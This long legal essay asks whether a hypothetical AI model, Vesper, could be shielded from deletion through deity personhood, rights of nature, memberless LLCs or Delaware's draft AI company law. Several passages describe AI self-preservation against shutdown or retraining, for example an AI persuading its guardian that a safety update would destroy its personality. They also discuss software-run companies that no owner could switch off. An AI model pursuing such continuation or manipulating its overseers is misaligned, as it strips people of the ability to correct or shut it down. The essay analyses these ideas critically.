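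The question could come up again. After protests and more than 50 petitions for review, the Court in 2019 referred wider questions about religious freedom to a larger bench. Nine judges heard 16 days of argument in April and May 2026. Deepak was among the lawyers who addressed them, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Reference*. The government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, urged the judges to respect the attributes that worshippers see in a deity, Verdictum (2026) reported. The constitution also lists fundamental duties, such as respecting the national flag, and K. Parameshwar, a lawyer appointed to assist the Court, warned that a deity with constitutional rights would have these duties too (LiveLaw's *Sabarimala Reference*, 2026).

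The judges reserved their decision on 14 May. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*, published on 25 November 2026, reports that a ruling is likely by 18 December. None of the referred questions is about whether deities have constitutional rights, so the judges may well leave Chandrachud's answer unchanged.

### A temple sues in London

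A legal person created by Indian religious custom may need help from a foreign court. In the 1970s a labourer in Pathur, a village in Tamil Nadu, dug up a twelfth-century bronze of the god Shiva near a ruined temple. Dealers smuggled it out of India, and a Canadian company, Bumper Development, bought it and sent it to the British Museum for restoration. Police seized it there. The Indian government and the temple itself were among the claimants against the company. The Indian side argued that an idol remains a juristic person however long it has been buried.

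In *Bumper Development Corporation v. Commissioner of Police* (1991), the Court of Appeal let the temple sue through a man who could represent it under Indian law, although English law's juristic persons were groups or successions of human beings. The temple was, on one view, "little more than a pile of stones". The judges allowed this out of respect for another country's legal system, and saw nothing in English public policy against it. They also agreed that the temple had a better title to the bronze than the company did.

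The decision rests on the temple's claim, so it gives weaker support to a deity suing in its own name. The English judges didn't create the temple's legal personality, so the decision would help an AI system only after a court in India or elsewhere had already made the system a legal person. The judges also still had to consider who owned the bronze.

### Ganguli's proposal

Prabuddha Ganguli, an Indian patent consultant, wants courts to extend the doctrine to generative AI so that it can hold patents. The background is a series of patent applications by Stephen Thaler, who also failed to register his program as the author of a picture. He applied in many countries, naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. South Africa, which doesn't examine the substance of patent applications, granted one. India's patent office objected in 2021 that DABUS wasn't a person, and the application was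 still pending in March 2024.

Ganguli starts with India's Patents Act, which allows a "person" who claims to be the "true and first inventor" to apply for a patent. The Act provides that "person" includes the government, but nowhere requires a human being. He then argues that if an idol can own property, go to court and count as an "individual" for tax, a judge could recognise an AI system as a juristic person too. He relies especially on the Ayodhya judgment, in which the Supreme Court discussed ships and companies as well as idols and explained that the law creates juristic persons when they serve a need.

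Ganguli's argument shows that the idea of a juristic person doesn't rule out software, but not that a court should recognise software as one. The Ayodhya judgment supports such recognition less than he suggests. The judges said that the reason for recognising a juristic person also limits its rights. An AI system recognised as a person so that it could hold patents would get only the rights it needed to hold them, and nothing in Ganguli's proposal would stop its developer from deleting it. He also quotes the Court's view that the rights of artificial persons ultimately serve human beings. A developer could point out that a patent system can serve human beings well if the developer gets the patent.

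### How an AI system compares with a deity

The Fellowship of Vesper can draw a better analogy from worship than from patents, but a judge would notice several differences between Vesper and a Hindu deity.

A ceremony held by the members to consecrate Vesper wouldn't alone make it a legal person. B. K. Mukherjea, a former chief justice of India, called it an "exploded theory" that an image becomes a legal person as soon as priests consecrate it. Lord Shaw based the idol's status on long-established Hindu religious customs and the courts' recognition of them, and judges have been cautious about other faiths. In 1940 the Privy Council refused to let a mosque in Lahore sue as an artificial person. Many Hindus bless their tools, cars and computers at the festival of Ayudha Puja, but this doesn't make the computers legal persons.

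The best precedent for a new kind of sacred object may be the 2000 ruling by India's Supreme Court that the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, is a juristic person because Sikhs revere it as their living Guru. People can copy a scripture, as they can an AI model, so the Court recognised a copy only once Sikhs had installed it in a gurdwara or another recognised public place. A judge could similarly recognise the copy of Vesper in the Fellowship's hall and ignore the thousands of instances that other customers use. But the judge might find the case for Vesper weaker, because Northgate released it only three years ago, while Sikhs have treated the scripture as their Guru for three centuries.

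The size of the Fellowship shouldn't matter much, since one family was enough in *Mullick*. But the worshippers are the people who benefit from a deity's property, so a court would probably want to know that there would still be some in twenty years.

A deity also needs property. The Fellowship could easily give Vesper a building or a fund, but not Vesper's own weights, which belong to Northgate. By contrast, the Mullicks' idol stood in the family's house, and nobody outside the family claimed it.

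The largest difference between Vesper and a deity is that Vesper can talk. A shebait expresses a deity's will, and the deity can't contradict him. People can challenge the shebait in court, but they argue from scripture, custom and the founder's documents. If the shebait of Vesper told a judge that Vesper wished to stay in its present hall, a rival could ask Vesper and might get a different answer, or several, depending on how the question was worded. The cases about deities don't help a judge decide whether to treat those answers as evidence of what Vesper wants. If the judge did, anyone able to retrain the model could change Vesper's will. If the judge ignored them, the law would be treating a system that produces fluent arguments as though it couldn't speak.

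The explanation for denying deities constitutional rights is also weaker for Vesper, because it relies on deities being passive and Vesper can act. But this won't necessarily help Vesper. Courts could safely be generous to idols partly because idols don't do anything that might hurt someone.

### Vesper in Chennai

Suppose the Fellowship opens a hall in Chennai. Northgate sells it a copy of Vesper's weights outright, the members install Vesper on a computer there, and a donor leaves a building whose rent is to pay for the electricity. Ten years later, the manager wants to erase Vesper and keep the rent.

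An Indian court would stop Vesper's custodian from keeping the rent, as the Bombay court stopped the attendants at Dakor, and ordinary trust law would be enough. To base an order against erasing Vesper on what Vesper is, the court would have to give it the same legal position as the Mullicks' idol. No Indian court has done this for software, and most judges would probably decline. If one agreed, Vesper would have protection against the custodian, and a member could enforce that protection as Vesper's next friend.

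The members might improve their chances by staying closer to Hindu tradition. They could consecrate the computer as an image of Saraswati, the goddess of learning, and worship her through it. A court would recognise that purpose much more readily. But the legal person would then be the worship of Saraswati, which could continue with a newer model or a stone statue. Even if the members worshipped Vesper under its own name, the manager could argue from the Ayodhya judgment that the legal person is the purpose, which would survive the loss of this file.

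None of this would bind Northgate in how it treats its own copies. It never dedicated them to anyone, and strangers' worship of its product doesn't make it a shebait. If the Indian government ordered the Fellowship to delete Vesper as dangerous, Vesper would have no constitutional claim of its own under Chandrachud's reasoning. The members could still invoke their freedom of religion, though the Indian constitution makes it subject to public order, morality and health.

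## Legal personhood for rivers and animals

Indian courts recognised Hindu deities as legal persons because people worshipped them. Since 2008, lawmakers and courts in several countries have given legal rights to rivers, forests and a lagoon, usually after long disputes over land or pollution. These cases appeal to supporters of AI rights because a river has no mind and no human members, yet someone can go to court in its name. American courts have refused to recognise similar rights for a monkey and several elephants.

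### Should trees have standing?

The idea goes back to Christopher Stone, an American law professor who published *Should Trees Have Standing?* in 1972. If a factory poisoned a stream, a court would normally consider only the harm to people who owned land along it. Those owners might not care enough to sue, or might take a payment and let the factory carry on. Stone proposed that a court should be able to appoint a guardian for the stream, as it would for an adult who couldn't manage her own affairs. The guardian could sue in the stream's name, the judge would count the damage to the stream itself, and the money the polluter paid would go towards restoring it. Stone knew this sounded odd, but he wrote that each earlier extension of rights had also been "a bit unthinkable".

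He hoped to influence a case already before the US Supreme Court. The Forest Service had approved Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a mountain valley in California. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued based on its long-standing concern for such places, without claiming that the resort would harm any of its members. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Court ruled four to three that the club lacked standing. Justice Douglas cited Stone in his dissent and argued that the valley itself should be the plaintiff. He wrote that ships and corporations could already be parties to lawsuits, and that people who knew the valley well could speak for it.

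The majority didn't have to decide whether a valley could sue, because nobody had sued in its name. The Sierra Club then amended its complaint to say that its members visited Mineral King, and Disney never built the resort. American environmental groups can usually find a hiker or a fisherman with standing, so they have had little need for Stone's idea since then.

### Who speaks for a river

SOAS's *Representing Rights of Nature* (2024) surveys the people and bodies that represent nature around the world and groups them by legal origin. Some get their role from legislation, a court, a local ordinance or a community's own declaration, while in other places the law lets anyone sue. Outcomes have varied widely among the main examples.

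| Entity | Who granted the status | Who speaks for it | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Urewera, a forest in New Zealand | Parliament, in 2014 | A board of six Tūhoe and three government members | A court declared that the board had made a decision unlawfully |
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Parliament, in 2017 | An office of two people | Officials must take the river's status into account |
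| Atrato River, Colombia | The Constitutional Court, in 2016 | A commission of officials, residents and nonprofits | The court ordered a clean-up, with limited results |
| Nature in Ecuador | Voters, in the 2008 constitution | Anyone | More than 70 cases, with mixed results |
| Mar Menor, a lagoon in Spain | Parliament, in 2022 | Three official bodies, and anyone may sue | The Constitutional Court upheld the statute in 2024 |

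The two New Zealand statutes settled historical claims by Māori groups against the government. The iwi (tribes) of the Whanganui River had sought recognition of their relationship with it since the 1870s, according to the NZ Herald. Their settlement included NZ$80 million in financial redress and NZ$30 million for a fund to improve the river's health.

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* (2017) gives the river "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". An office of two people speaks for the river, one nominated by the iwi (Māori tribes) and the other by a government minister. They must act in the river's interests, and they aren't personally liable for what they do in good faith. Officials who make decisions affecting the river must consider its status, and any written decision they have to issue must explain how they did so. But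 officials keep their discretion, and the Act doesn't change existing private property or rights to water unless it expressly provides otherwise.

Te Urewera shows that a legal person's guardians may also need oversight. In 2022 its board decided to remove old government huts from the forest, and the trust representing Tūhoe, the local iwi, directed the burning of 29 of them. Wharenui Tuna, a member of Tūhoe, went to court. RNZ (2023) reported that someone burned ten more after a judge had ordered a halt, though the trust denied responsibility. According to the NZ Herald, Justice Downs of the High Court stressed that the demolition could have been lawful and that the fault lay in how the guardians and officials had reached their decision. The court later declared the decision-making unlawful but declined to grant what it called "more onerous" remedies, as the board noted in Scoop's *Te Urewera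 Board And Tūhoe Look To The Future After Court Resolution*. Tuna was therefore able to hold the guardians to account, but only after the huts were gone. A similar declaration would be little use to an AI system whose guardian had already let someone delete it.

In Colombia, residents of the Chocó region sued the government over illegal mining that was poisoning the Atrato River with mercury, citing their own rights to life, health and water. The Constitutional Court agreed with them and also ruled that the river itself had rights, which they had not asked it to do. The court made the environment ministry one of the river's guardians, even though the residents had sued because of the government's neglect.

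Ecuador goes furthest, because any person or community can enforce nature's rights. In the first such case, in 2011, landowners complained that damage to the Vilcabamba River was causing floods and erosion on their property. A court ordered a clean-up and an apology from officials who had started building a road without an environmental permit. The landowners returned to court in 2018, arguing that nobody had enforced the order. A later ruling protected Los Cedros, a cloud forest where companies held a mining concession, and mining stopped within about a month.

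### Why two attempts failed

In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared that the Ganges and Yamuna rivers were legal persons and living entities, and appointed state officials to act as their parents. The state appealed almost at once, asking, among other things, whether it would have to compensate the families of people who drowned, and how its officials could protect rivers that also flowed through other states. India's Supreme Court stayed the ruling that July, so it has no effect for now.

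Voters in Toledo, Ohio, approved the Lake Erie Bill of Rights in February 2019. Five years earlier, toxic algae in the lake had made the city's tap water unsafe to drink. The new law gave the lake the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let residents sue polluters on its behalf. A farm sued the city the next day, because no farmer can prevent all fertiliser from running off a field. The judge refused to let supporters join the case on the lake's behalf, noting that Douglas had been in dissent and that a district court was "not the appropriate body to take that leap". In February 2020 he struck down the law because it was too vague and exceeded the city's powers.

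Viktoria Kahui, an economist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, and two colleagues compared 14 well-documented cases from around the world, including these two. They recorded who had campaigned for nature, what economic activity threatened it, and how long the conflict had lasted. They also recorded the area covered, its legal status and guardians, and the rules on liability and funding. The aim was to produce hypotheses, not test them, according to Kahui's slides for the University of Otago (2024). In all the cases, local or Indigenous people and environmentalists had resisted economic pressure for many years, but the legal designs varied widely. Kahui thinks the Ganges and Lake Erie measures failed because nobody knew who would be liable for what, and that the best model is the Whanganui statute, which settles such questions in detail.

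That explanation is plausible, but it is based on two failures. Clearer rules on liability wouldn't have given Toledo the power to pass its law. The study also can't show whether legal rights help nature. Kahui explains in Mongabay's *How do rights of nature and legal personhood laws differ* that many of these laws set no ecological targets and that nobody measured the condition of the rivers and forests before and after the laws passed. She considers the Whanganui settlement mainly a tool of reconciliation with Māori.

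*Rethinking Nature's Rights* (Bustos, 2026) gives the fullest criticism of what happens after these cases are won. Camila Bustos was herself a plaintiff in the case in which Colombia's Supreme Court recognised the Amazon's rights in 2018 and ordered the government to act against deforestation, but she doubts that the recognition has reduced deforestation. She finds that judges tend to copy a standard list of rights, such as protection and restoration, from one ruling to the next without explaining what each requires. They often can't fund their orders and don't always arrange for anyone to monitor compliance. Guardians may not know what they are allowed to do. For example, Colombia's environment ministry and the Atrato's expert panel disagreed over whether the river's guardians could take part in criminal trials.

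Bustos also concludes that the plaintiffs in every case she reviewed could probably have won under existing law, because they had claims of their own. This is the most important point for anyone hoping to use these cases as a model for AI. The government had violated the Atrato residents' constitutional rights to health and water, for example, so they could probably have won even if the court had not recognised the river's rights.

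### A monkey and six elephants

Animals have not done better than rivers in United States courts, even though animals can suffer. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued the president over naval sonar on behalf of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The Ninth Circuit appeals court saw no reason why the Constitution would stop Congress from letting animals sue, but found that Congress had not done so in the laws the lawyer relied on.

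The same court applied that reasoning in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). Naruto, a macaque in Indonesia, had apparently taken photographs of himself with a camera belonging to the wildlife photographer David Slater. Slater published them, and the campaign group PETA sued him for infringing the monkey's copyright. The judges dismissed the claim because the Copyright Act doesn't expressly allow animals to sue. They also criticized PETA as Naruto's representative because it had not shown a closer relationship with him than with other animals. Before the court ruled, PETA had also made its own settlement with Slater and tried to drop the appeal.

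The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has instead tried habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. It asked New York's courts to move an elephant called Happy from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. Happy had passed a test of self-recognition by touching a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror. In 2022 the state's highest court accepted that elephants are intelligent but ruled against her by five votes to two. It held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and that extending it to animals, which can't take on legal duties, would unsettle farming, medical research and pet ownership. It said any such change was for the legislature to make. Judge Wilson, dissenting, pointed out that judges had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property.

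In January 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar petition for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The court held that the state's habeas corpus statute applies only to persons, and that an elephant isn't one, however sophisticated its mind or social life.

Ecuador's Constitutional Court has been more generous, holding in 2022 that individual wild animals have rights as part of nature. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey whom officials had taken from the woman who had kept her for 18 years and put in a zoo. She died soon after the move, before the court ruled.

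### From rivers to machines

The political scientist Joshua Gellers makes the most developed case for applying these precedents to AI. In *Rights for Robots* (2020), he argues that environmental law may suit intelligent machines better than human rights law does, because it has already given legal status to things nothing like humans. He thinks a thing's relationships with others can matter as well as its mental abilities. He doesn't claim that every machine would qualify.

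The analogy's premise is that the law can grant legal personhood to something that is neither a human being nor a group of human beings. The Whanganui statute shows that a legislature can do this. Colombian judges have done it without the legislature, but American judges have consistently told campaigners to ask lawmakers instead.

A more controversial premise is that something can hold rights without having feelings. Many philosophers think a right protects someone's interests, and that only a being whose life can go well or badly from its own point of view has interests in the relevant sense. As Christine Korsgaard puts it, sharpening a knife is good for the knife, but not from the knife's point of view. Poisoning a river harms the fish and the people who drink from it, but the river has no point of view from which it is worse off. On this view, the Whanganui statute works like a trust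 for everyone who depends on the river, and calling the river a person is a respectful fiction.

A simple reply is that lawmakers decide what has legal rights, so a river has them if a statute says it does. The Whanganui iwi would also reject the description of the river as an unfeeling thing, since they regard it as a living whole to which they belong. In practice, it may not matter who is right, because the office that speaks for the river has the same powers on either view.

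Whether an AI system can feel affects the argument for protecting it. The river cases show that the law could protect a system that feels nothing, but lawmakers would want to know which humans the protection was for. A system that can suffer has a stronger moral claim than a river, but its case would be closer to that of Happy the elephant, whose capacity to suffer didn't persuade the court. Feeling doesn't seem to have decided any of these cases. The rivers gained legal personhood where organised communities had a strong claim of their own, while the elephants' supporters had no comparable claim against the zoos.

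The weakest premise is that the reasons for protecting rivers also apply to AI systems. New Zealand was making amends for historical injustice. In Colombia, illegal mining was poisoning a river that people relied on for water and food, and in Ecuador's first case, damage to a river was flooding and eroding people's land. Chatbot users may be very attached to a model, but when a company retires it, the company usually offers them another.

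### Ownership and copying

In the New Zealand cases, the government mostly gave away its own property. Te Urewera had been a national park, and the Whanganui statute transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river without affecting private owners. In Ecuador, companies lost permission to mine in Los Cedros because of the court's ruling. None of these cases resembles taking a product away from the company that made it. The closest equivalent for AI would be a government that developed its own model and later passed a statute giving the model legal ownership of its weights.

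Such a statute would also have to define the model. A river is in one place, and the Whanganui statute defines the river's catchment by reference to a survey plan. Lawmakers could identify a file of model weights by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Every exact copy has the same hash, but changing a single number in the file produces a different one, so a developer could evade the law by making a trivial change and deleting the original. A looser definition that covered any substantially similar model would raise the question of how much retraining turns one legal person into another.

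The statute would also have to state whether each copy was a separate person. If so, anyone with enough storage could quickly create a million legal persons. If all copies counted as one person, its guardian could agree to the deletion of all but one, and users who relied on the others would have no legal grounds to object.

### A ward that can persuade its guardian

Gurman and Kieser (2025) compared guardianship in 12 rights-of-nature initiatives. They argue that guardians gain political and legal power, so it matters why people consider them competent to speak for nature. A river can't correct a guardian who misrepresents it, and Naruto couldn't object when PETA settled.

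An AI system could object to its guardian's decisions, which might make the guardian more accountable. A teenager's guardian normally has to listen to what the teenager wants, and a court could require the same for an AI system. The Whanganui office has to act in the river's interests, which people can study by testing the water and counting fish, but there is no agreed test for whether retraining is good for an AI system. Its guardian would probably rely heavily on what the system said, even though the developer had trained it to say things that people find convincing.

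The guardian might then become the system's agent. The system might persuade her that it needs more computers, or that a safety update would destroy its personality. She could take those demands to court with the authority of an independent person, and a judge might not realise they came almost unaltered from the system. A statute could reduce this risk by appointing two guardians with different loyalties, as New Zealand did, and by having someone who doesn't talk to the system review their decisions.

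### Who pays for harm

Uttarakhand's question about liability for drowned swimmers would be harder to answer for AI. People worry about a river's liability mainly because of floods, which nobody thinks the river intends, but an AI system can give dangerous medical advice or break into a computer network. If the system became a legal person with liabilities, like the Whanganui River, its developer might argue that victims should sue the system, which might have no money.

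A Peruvian court avoided part of this problem in 2024, when it recognised the rights of the Marañón River but said the river had no legal duties. Lawmakers could do the same for an AI system and keep the company running it liable for any harm, which would be better for victims. But the company would then have to pay for the mistakes of a product that the law forbade it to switch off, and it could fairly ask to be released from one obligation or the other.

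### Joan Pratt's request

These cases would give Joan Pratt, the retired teacher who wants to be Vesper's guardian, very little help in an American court. After *Naruto*, a federal judge would look for a statute that expressly allows an AI system to sue, and there isn't one. Experts who testified to Vesper's intelligence would probably achieve no more than the experts in Happy's case did. Pratt's lawyer would also risk sanctions. In 2017 a lawyer sued on behalf of the Colorado River, then withdrew the suit after the state attorney general's office threatened to seek sanctions against him.

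Even if a judge appointed Pratt as Vesper's guardian, she would need to show that Northgate was breaking some law by deleting Vesper. The Sierra Club could argue that the Forest Service had violated statutes on the use of public land, and the Atrato's residents could point to their constitution. But Northgate is deleting its own property, so Vesper has no claim for a guardian to bring on its behalf.

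Pratt would do better to campaign for a statute in a state that hasn't prohibited AI personhood. The legislature could pass a Vesper Act modelled on the Whanganui one. The state would buy a copy of the weights and the right to run them, and transfer both to Vesper. Pratt and a state official would become its guardians, with a fund to pay for computers and any damages. They would have to keep one instance running and couldn't agree to its deletion. This could protect that copy in the state's courts. A federal court would still have to decide whether deletion was a concrete injury to Vesper, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that violating a statute doesn't automatically cause a concrete injury.

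Most of the protection under the Vesper Act would come from the purchase and the fund. The legislature could provide much the same protection by giving the copy and the money to a public trust, without making Vesper a legal person. Pratt might still prefer the Act because official recognition would matter to her in itself, as it does to the Whanganui iwi.

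## Companies run by AI and laws that deny AI personhood

Joan Pratt, the retired teacher who wants to be Vesper's guardian, would need a legislature to make Vesper a legal person, whereas a company already is one. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that an ordinary American company can lose its last owner and carry on, with software making its decisions. Delaware officials have drafted a bill that would let AI agents manage companies openly, though each company would have to keep an owner. Several other states have instead passed laws that bar AI systems from being legal persons.

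### A company that nobody owns

The argument is about limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners, called members, normally aren't liable for the company's debts. A corporation must have a board of directors, but an LLC's members can arrange its management almost however they like in a private contract called the operating agreement.

In Bayern's method, a founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. She transfers the program's hardware and any intellectual property rights in the program to the company. Then she resigns, leaving the company with no members.

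The company, not the program, is the legal person, but the operating agreement gives the program's decisions legal effect, so in practice the program can buy a house, sign a contract or hire a lawyer. The program could be as simple as an online broker of cloud storage. The company would have to obey the law like any other, and people could sue it.

The third step matters most for protecting an AI system. If a company owned Vesper's weights and nobody owned the company, no owner could order the weights deleted. That would be stronger protection than a church or charity can give, since their human directors can still shut the system down. But the founder has to own the weights before she can transfer them to the company. Northgate could therefore set up such a company for Vesper, but Vesper's worshippers couldn't, just as they couldn't put Northgate's property in a trust.

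Vesper would also run the company that owned it. It could agree to sell itself or to let a customer retrain it, and anyone who could talk it into a bad contract could take its money. A trustee has a duty to refuse such deals, but a company without members has nobody inside it to object.

### Would the law let the company continue?

Most of the controversy is about the founder's resignation. Many states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which a company dissolves after 90 days in a row without members. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the statute lists the dissolution rules that an agreement can't change and the 90-day rule isn't on the list.

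Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to this argument, relies partly on New York's statute, which defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". In his view, a company with no members therefore stops being an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets a company survive for a time after losing its last member. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for replacing a member who leaves.

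Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about definitions, but those provisions probably had a more modest purpose. Lawyers sometimes form "shelf" companies and keep them until a client needs one, and a company whose only owner has died needs time to find a new one. A judge could accept that an operating agreement may extend the 90-day limit but doubt that it may abolish it.

Scherer objects more broadly that courts would refuse to accept such a strange result. Bayern asks how the question would reach a court. He imagines a robot's company buying a house for $350,000 and the neighbours discovering the arrangement eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It's unclear what legal claim the neighbours would have, or who should get the house if a court dissolved the company.

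This is a good reason for judges not to undo old transactions, but they could leave the sale alone and still dissolve the company. The company would go on existing while someone paid its debts and disposed of its property, which can take years, and Bayern suggests that software could do this work too. For Vesper, though, the company's main property would be the weights. Whoever wound up the company might have to sell them to pay creditors, and the buyer could delete them.

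Bayern also offers ways to get a similar result without a memberless company. The founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and resign from both. Or she could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to always vote no. A simpler version would have four sympathetic members who could interfere with the software only if all four agreed.

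Vesper's supporters would probably do best with the four-member company, since judges are used to companies that need unanimous consent. But the four members could still agree to delete Vesper, and a court can dissolve a deadlocked company if a member asks, although courts rarely do.

No court seems to have ruled on an LLC set up in this way. GovTech reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said AI probably couldn't start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Bayern's method uses a human founder, so this is a weak objection to it. He also points out that one willing state would be enough, because American courts normally apply the law of a company's home state to questions about its internal management.

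### LoPucki's warning

The law professor Lynn LoPucki agreed with Bayern's reading of the statutes but was alarmed by it. Bayern quotes LoPucki's warning that the "survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the argument.

LoPucki's article *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) predicts that companies controlled only by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Prosecutors can imprison human managers, and the fear of prison restrains many others, but software can't be imprisoned. A company would also give it a respectable identity, so suppliers and banks might not realise they were dealing with software. States would struggle to stop such companies, because they often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move to another state or country, and governments compete for the registration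 fees.

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, suggests that newer laws requiring companies to disclose their owners have partly addressed these concerns, and cites the US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. That is now doubtful for companies formed in the United States, which the Treasury exempted in March 2025 from reporting their owners under the Act.

The company would be useful to Vesper because no owner could switch the software off. LoPucki's warning is about this same feature, which would leave no owner able to shut the software down even for a good reason. The state could still ask a court to dissolve the company, but only after discovering what it was doing.

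### Nonprofits without members

Nonprofit corporations might seem like an easier route, since many already have no members. California lets a charity's founding documents provide for no members, in which case the board makes the decisions they would have made. The founder wouldn't need to get around any 90-day rule.

Bayern's argument works for LLCs because an operating agreement can do without a board, but it doesn't carry over to nonprofit corporations. A nonprofit corporation must have a board, and in Delaware and California only humans can sit on it. California lets the board delegate the charity's management, but only if the board keeps ultimate direction of the charity's affairs. The Keeling Foundation could therefore ask Vesper to choose which researchers get grants, but its directors would have to be able to overrule or replace Vesper.

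A founder could instead form an LLC with a charitable purpose, which many states allow, but the LLC would have trouble getting a tax exemption. Under 2021 IRS guidance, an LLC can qualify as a 501(c)(3) organisation only if its members are themselves 501(c)(3) organisations or government bodies. A company with no members would be a poor fit for that rule. If a charity became its member to satisfy the IRS, the charity's human directors would control the company again.

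### Brensing's holding company

Karsten Brensing, of the AGI Rights Project, wants to give AI systems a legal role while keeping a human in control. Brensing proposes that an AI system run the day-to-day business of an operating company, which could own assets, sell services and sign contracts. A holding company would own the operating company and act as its director. A natural person would control the holding company, which would have a veto and the authority to shut down the AI system.

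The operating company's articles would require it to spend half its profits on research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible recognition of artificial entities, and to keep the other half to improve and maintain itself. It would publish quarterly reports and have an outside audit every year. The holding company would suspend the AI system at once in cases such as a criminal violation or a serious security breach.

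Humans would still legally control the AI system, though Brensing presents this as cooperation between humans and AI. An owner who shut down the system for no good reason might face bad publicity and awkward questions from auditors, which Brensing counts as deterrents to abuse. But the AI system couldn't sue, and the proposal names nobody who could sue on its behalf to keep it running.

When Brensing wrote, a pilot was "under development" that would use a limited company in Cyprus, where one company can be the director of another. The pilot could provide evidence about whether banks and customers will deal with such a business, but it can't show how a court would treat an AI system's claim against its owner, because the structure gives the system no such claim.

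The advocacy budget is the oddest part of the plan. If the business succeeded, an AI system would earn money to campaign for the recognition of AI systems, and the human in charge would have to decide whether the system was promoting its own interests.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, so its company law has influence far beyond the state. In June 2026 a state committee proposed a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June, would make an AI agent the company's manager, conducting its business "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, whether or not for profit.

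Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay founded Norm Ai, the company leading the plan's work with industry. The two argue that a ban on businesses run by AI would fail and the activity would move abroad or onto anonymous networks. A company with a name, a bank balance and a log of its actions would at least give an injured customer someone to sue.

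An AIC would have exactly one member, who would be responsible for keeping it "adequately capitalized". Its assets would have to exceed its debts by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. If the company ran short, the member would have to pay in more, and the company's creditors could enforce that duty. In return, the member generally wouldn't be liable for what the company did. The exceptions include fraud, acts that the member knew or should have known were illegal, and letting the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

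The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action it took. The member would keep all records of the business, including what the agent received and produced, for two years after the trial, and state officials could inspect them. But Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that the proposal would exempt many of the records submitted to regulators from the state's freedom of information law.

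The programme would last 30 months, and each company would have to finish its test within 24. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would choose the participants. Each applicant would have to swear that it had "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent when its test ended, or earlier if officials suspended it. The draft doesn't define "terminate", but the word probably means stopping the agent from acting, which an owner could do without deleting any weights.

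Officials would also have unusually strong powers to intervene. The Secretary of State could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law or harming the state's interests. The participant could appeal to the committee, but the draft allows no further appeal.

### What an AIC would do for Vesper

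The Delaware General Assembly draft closes all of Bayern's routes for an AIC. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and the operating agreement can't change that. The limit of one member rules out the thousand strangers, and two AICs can't own each other because an AIC can't be the member of another AIC. One gap remains, because the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, which might itself have no human owners if Bayern is right. The committee could refuse such an applicant, though.

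Suppose the Keeling Foundation is a Delaware corporation, wins its dispute with Northgate, and forms an AIC with Vesper as the manager. Vesper could then sign contracts for the company. The foundation could retrain Vesper at any time, because the draft lets the member change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". It would have to update the operating agreement only if the agreement's description of Vesper became incorrect. It could also dissolve the company, unless the operating agreement took that power away.

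The foundation could promise in the operating agreement to keep Vesper running, but nobody could make it keep that promise. Only the company and its member can enforce the agreement, and only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft, Vesper would have to persuade the foundation to file any case, even one against the foundation itself.

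The member owes duties of loyalty and care to the company, which don't necessarily protect its AI manager because the business might do better with a newer model. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" where it refers to the manager, so that the rules for managers can apply to software, but it gives the agent no right to keep the job.

### Critics of the Delaware plan

Much of the criticism is about liability. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), the law professor Andrew Baker called the owners' liability shield too generous and said the state hadn't justified it well enough. The draft supports his concern, because if the software made a costly mistake that wasn't the member's fault, the victims could recover only what the company had, plus whatever the member should have paid in. Their protection would therefore depend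 heavily on the minimum capital, and the draft gives no figure for it.

Contracts may also cause problems. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, argues that a court couldn't use the duties to hold capital, keep a log and warn customers to decide whether a particular contract signed by the agent binds the company. But the draft makes the manager the company's agent, so judges could apply the ordinary law of agency. They would then have to determine what the agent had authority to do, which may be hard when the agent is a program that interprets its own instructions.

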